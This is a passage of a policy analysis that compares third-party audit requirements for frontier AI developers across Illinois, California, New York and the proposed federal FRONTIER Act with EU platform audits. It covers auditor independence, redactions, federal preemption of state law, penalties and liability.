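New legislation would also have to deal with models that a developer never sells. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development until a model reaches the market. Signatories of the Code promise to manage risks during development as well, but the promise is voluntary. An audit duty with the same scope as the AI Act could therefore miss these models.

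## How US rules for frontier AI compare with the platform audit

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, unless Congress overrides the requirement first. The EU's AI Act has no such requirement. Illinois was the third state to pass a safety law for these companies, after California and New York, and the first to include an audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

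### How California and New York lost their audits

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly third-party audits of frontier AI developers. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's requirements, including a duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. A state agency would have written rules for the audits, and the attorney general could have read the unredacted report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used.

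California's AI policy working group then recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators added them to the successor bill, SB 53, in a weaker form. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that auditors would have checked only whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law left them out.

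SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*), but it can comply by reporting that none took part.

New York also dropped an audit requirement from its RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit with a published summary among the Act's original duties. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced the audit with disclosure rules copied from California. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

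### The three audit clauses

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, contains one audit clause. The main federal bill, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains two: a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one, and continuous assessment of the largest developers by a licensed "independent verification organization" (verifier).

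| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years |
| **Who chooses the reviewer** | The developer | The developer | The developer, among licensed organisations |
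| **Yardstick** | One section of the law, which includes following the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | Whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk enough |
| **Access** | Necessary "materials" | Materials, staff and systems | Materials, staff and systems |
| **Compulsory tests** | None | None | Left to regulations and the verifier's approved plan |
| **Conclusion** | Whether the developer "substantially complied" | The same, for the framework | A detailed assessment and a list of deficiencies |
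| **During an investigation** | No rule | No rule | Officials can order an extra assessment |
| **Largest civil penalty** | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |

The rules for both compliance audits let the developer pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Unlike the platform rules, these clauses do not expressly bar the auditor from selling related consulting to the developer, and do not limit how many years one firm can keep the work.

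### What the Illinois auditor can and cannot judge

The Illinois law lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but the developer sets those thresholds. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether those standards are good enough.

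The developer can also change the framework during the year. It must publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but the law doesn't require it to publish before acting on the new version. Suppose a developer drops a promised test on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March and publishes the change on 30 March. It has met the deadline, but the auditor would have to decide which version of the framework applied on 10 March.

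The audit covers only Section 10 of the law, whereas a platform audit covers every duty in the relevant chapter of the Digital Services Act. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, and the protections for whistleblowers are in Section 20, so the auditor doesn't have to check either. This gap is serious because outsiders may never learn of an incident that a developer doesn't report.

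The developer may stop the auditor from taking notes or keeping copies. Some restrictions are reasonable, but an auditor without notes can't easily justify its conclusion later, and the next auditor can't recheck the work. The developer could keep the evidence in a locked room on its premises for several years, which would preserve it and protect it from theft.

Illinois officials may see no more of a developer's report than the public does. The developer sends them the redacted version, and the law lets the developer withhold the same passages even when officials ask for access. Another clause exempts unredacted reports that the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could probably demand an unredacted report in a lawsuit.

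The first audit reports may not appear until 2029. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that day would have almost nothing to examine. The law also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delayed start leaves roughly a year and a half to build auditing expertise.

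### Licensed verifiers in the federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows only that the bill was referred to two House committees. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

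To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods to the Commerce Department for approval. It can lose the licence if a model it verified proves inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. A verifier could therefore lose its whole business by being too lenient, while a platform auditor risks little. Verifiers may also protect themselves by listing every conceivable deficiency, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

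The verifier reports to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether that response is enough. Platform auditors have no similar right to assess the platform's response. The bill sets no penalty for refusing a recommendation, though the department could require corrective action through its regulations.

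If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model, at first for up to 45 days. The order can take effect without a judge's approval.

The bill's definition of adequate protection is less convincing. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier valued a model's benefits at $200 billion and the damage from a catastrophe at $2 trillion, a 9% chance of catastrophe would have an expected cost of $180 billion, and the developer's precautions would be acceptable. Few people would call that safe. The test also requires verifiers to estimate a model's economic benefits, which an expert on biological weapons has no special ability to do. A maximum acceptable probability for each kind of catastrophe would be easier to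 audit.

The duty to hire a verifier would begin one year after the department licenses the first verifier able to take on a client. If Congress passed the bill by 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June 2027. If the first licence then took six months, the largest developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire a verifier. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin. Congress's auditors would report every year on how many verifiers exist and what keeps other organisations from becoming verifiers, which would at least make a shortage visible.

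### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's main provisions. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence, and they would periodically evaluate a developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. As in the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

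The two texts set a similar threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. They differ more in who could stop a model. According to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), Anthropic's draft would leave that decision to a federal judge, not an agency. This would make it harder for an administration to punish a developer it dislikes, but the government would have to win in court before it could stop a dangerous release.

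Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The FRONTIER Act would also bar every federal official except the Secretary of Commerce, even the President, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would give the Secretary a much faster power to act.

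Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June. After the criticism, the company conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Clearer wording on state laws would not address Hashim's objection about stopping a dangerous model.

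### The Illinois audit under EU rules

The FRONTIER Act's verification clause is stronger as written, but the Illinois clause is the strongest that is already law. Suppose a developer has to meet 40 requirements under the Illinois clause, counting each promise in its framework separately, and released four models during the year. The table shows how an auditor might report the same findings under the Illinois clause and under the platform rules.

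| Finding | Illinois report | Grade under the platform rules |
|---|---|---|
| The developer skipped a promised biological test on one model | A material deviation, with an explanation | Negative |
| It published the report on another model two days late | Possibly no mention, if the auditor considers the delay immaterial | Positive with comments, if the delay is below the auditor's published threshold |
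| The auditor couldn't establish whether the protections against theft work | Perhaps only a hint, in the description of the information reviewed | No grade, with reasons |
| The framework's definition of an "adequate" safeguard looks weak | No required comment | Positive with comments |
| The other 36 requirements are in order | Part of a general statement | Positive |

In Illinois, the auditor could still conclude that the developer had "substantially complied". Under the EU rules, the overall opinion would be negative because of the skipped test. Most platforms also get a negative overall opinion, so it would add little information. The 40 separate conclusions would be far more useful, especially the one on theft, because a reader of the Illinois report might assume that the auditor had checked the protections against theft and found them sound.

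EU disclosure rules would change more than the grades. The developer would have to send the authorities the complete report and publish a reply to every recommendation, so it would have to say publicly what it intends to do about the skipped test. The auditor would also have to disclose its materiality threshold and attach its contract, though the developer could remove confidential terms from the public copy. Illinois should keep its own publication deadline, which is 30 days after the developer receives the report, because the EU allows three months.

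The developer could keep its weak definition of "adequate" even if the auditor commented on it. The developer would also still choose its auditor.

### Compelled speech and trade secrets

The US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts accept many rules that require plain facts, such as product warnings, but are more skeptical of rules that require opinions on contested subjects. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld a block on a California law that required online businesses to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Weeks later, the same court sided with X against another California law that required social networks to report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. Both laws resemble the EU's systemic risk rules, so US legislators probably couldn't copy those rules for platforms.

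An audit of catastrophic AI risks should be easier to defend. Whether a developer ran a test before a release is a matter of fact, and preventing a biological attack has little to do with regulating opinion. But a developer might object to publishing an auditor's view that its safeguards are inadequate, because that is a judgement it disputes. Legislators therefore have a legal reason, as well as a political one, to prefer audits of compliance to audits of adequacy. They could reduce the risk of a legal challenge by having the regulator, rather than the developer, publish the auditor's report.

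Trade secrets have constitutional protection too. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the federal government may owe compensation if it reveals trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. This helps explain why the US texts allow generous redactions and exempt the reports from public records laws. It doesn't justify hiding passages from officials, as the Illinois text may allow. The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials the verifier's full report and let them review redactions that seem too broad.

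### Federal law over state law

Both federal proposals would override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes this as a ban on new state laws. But the clause also covers enforcement and sets no baseline for what counts as "new", so developers could argue that it cancels the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

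Illinois planned more carefully for a federal law. It lets developers comply with its audit rules by following a federal law that the state has designated, but only if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Congress could adopt the same principle and let state audits continue until the federal ones begin. Otherwise, developers might have no compulsory audit for a year or more while the Commerce Department writes its rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft by the same two sponsors would have overridden state laws for only three years. The bill they introduced sets no end date for the override.

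### Lawsuits in place of a supervisor

The European Commission can investigate a platform and fine it without going to court. In Illinois, an emergency management agency receives the developers' reports, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty for breaking the audit rules, and must sue to do so. The penalties are also much smaller than the EU's. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would risk $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act, 6% of yearly turnover, would be $600 million for a company that size.

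Private lawsuits could add some pressure. The Illinois law does not let individuals sue over a breach of the law itself, but it leaves their other legal remedies intact. If an auditor recommends a stronger filter, the developer ignores the advice, and someone then uses the model to hurt people, the victims could cite the audit report as evidence of negligence. The risk of such a suit may give recommendations more force than the law does, but it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to press for vague findings. Victims also cannot bring such a case until the harm has happened.

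The federal bill would largely protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, but this version goes too far, since it would cover a verifier that did hardly any checking. A careless verifier could lose its licence, but victims could not recover damages from it.
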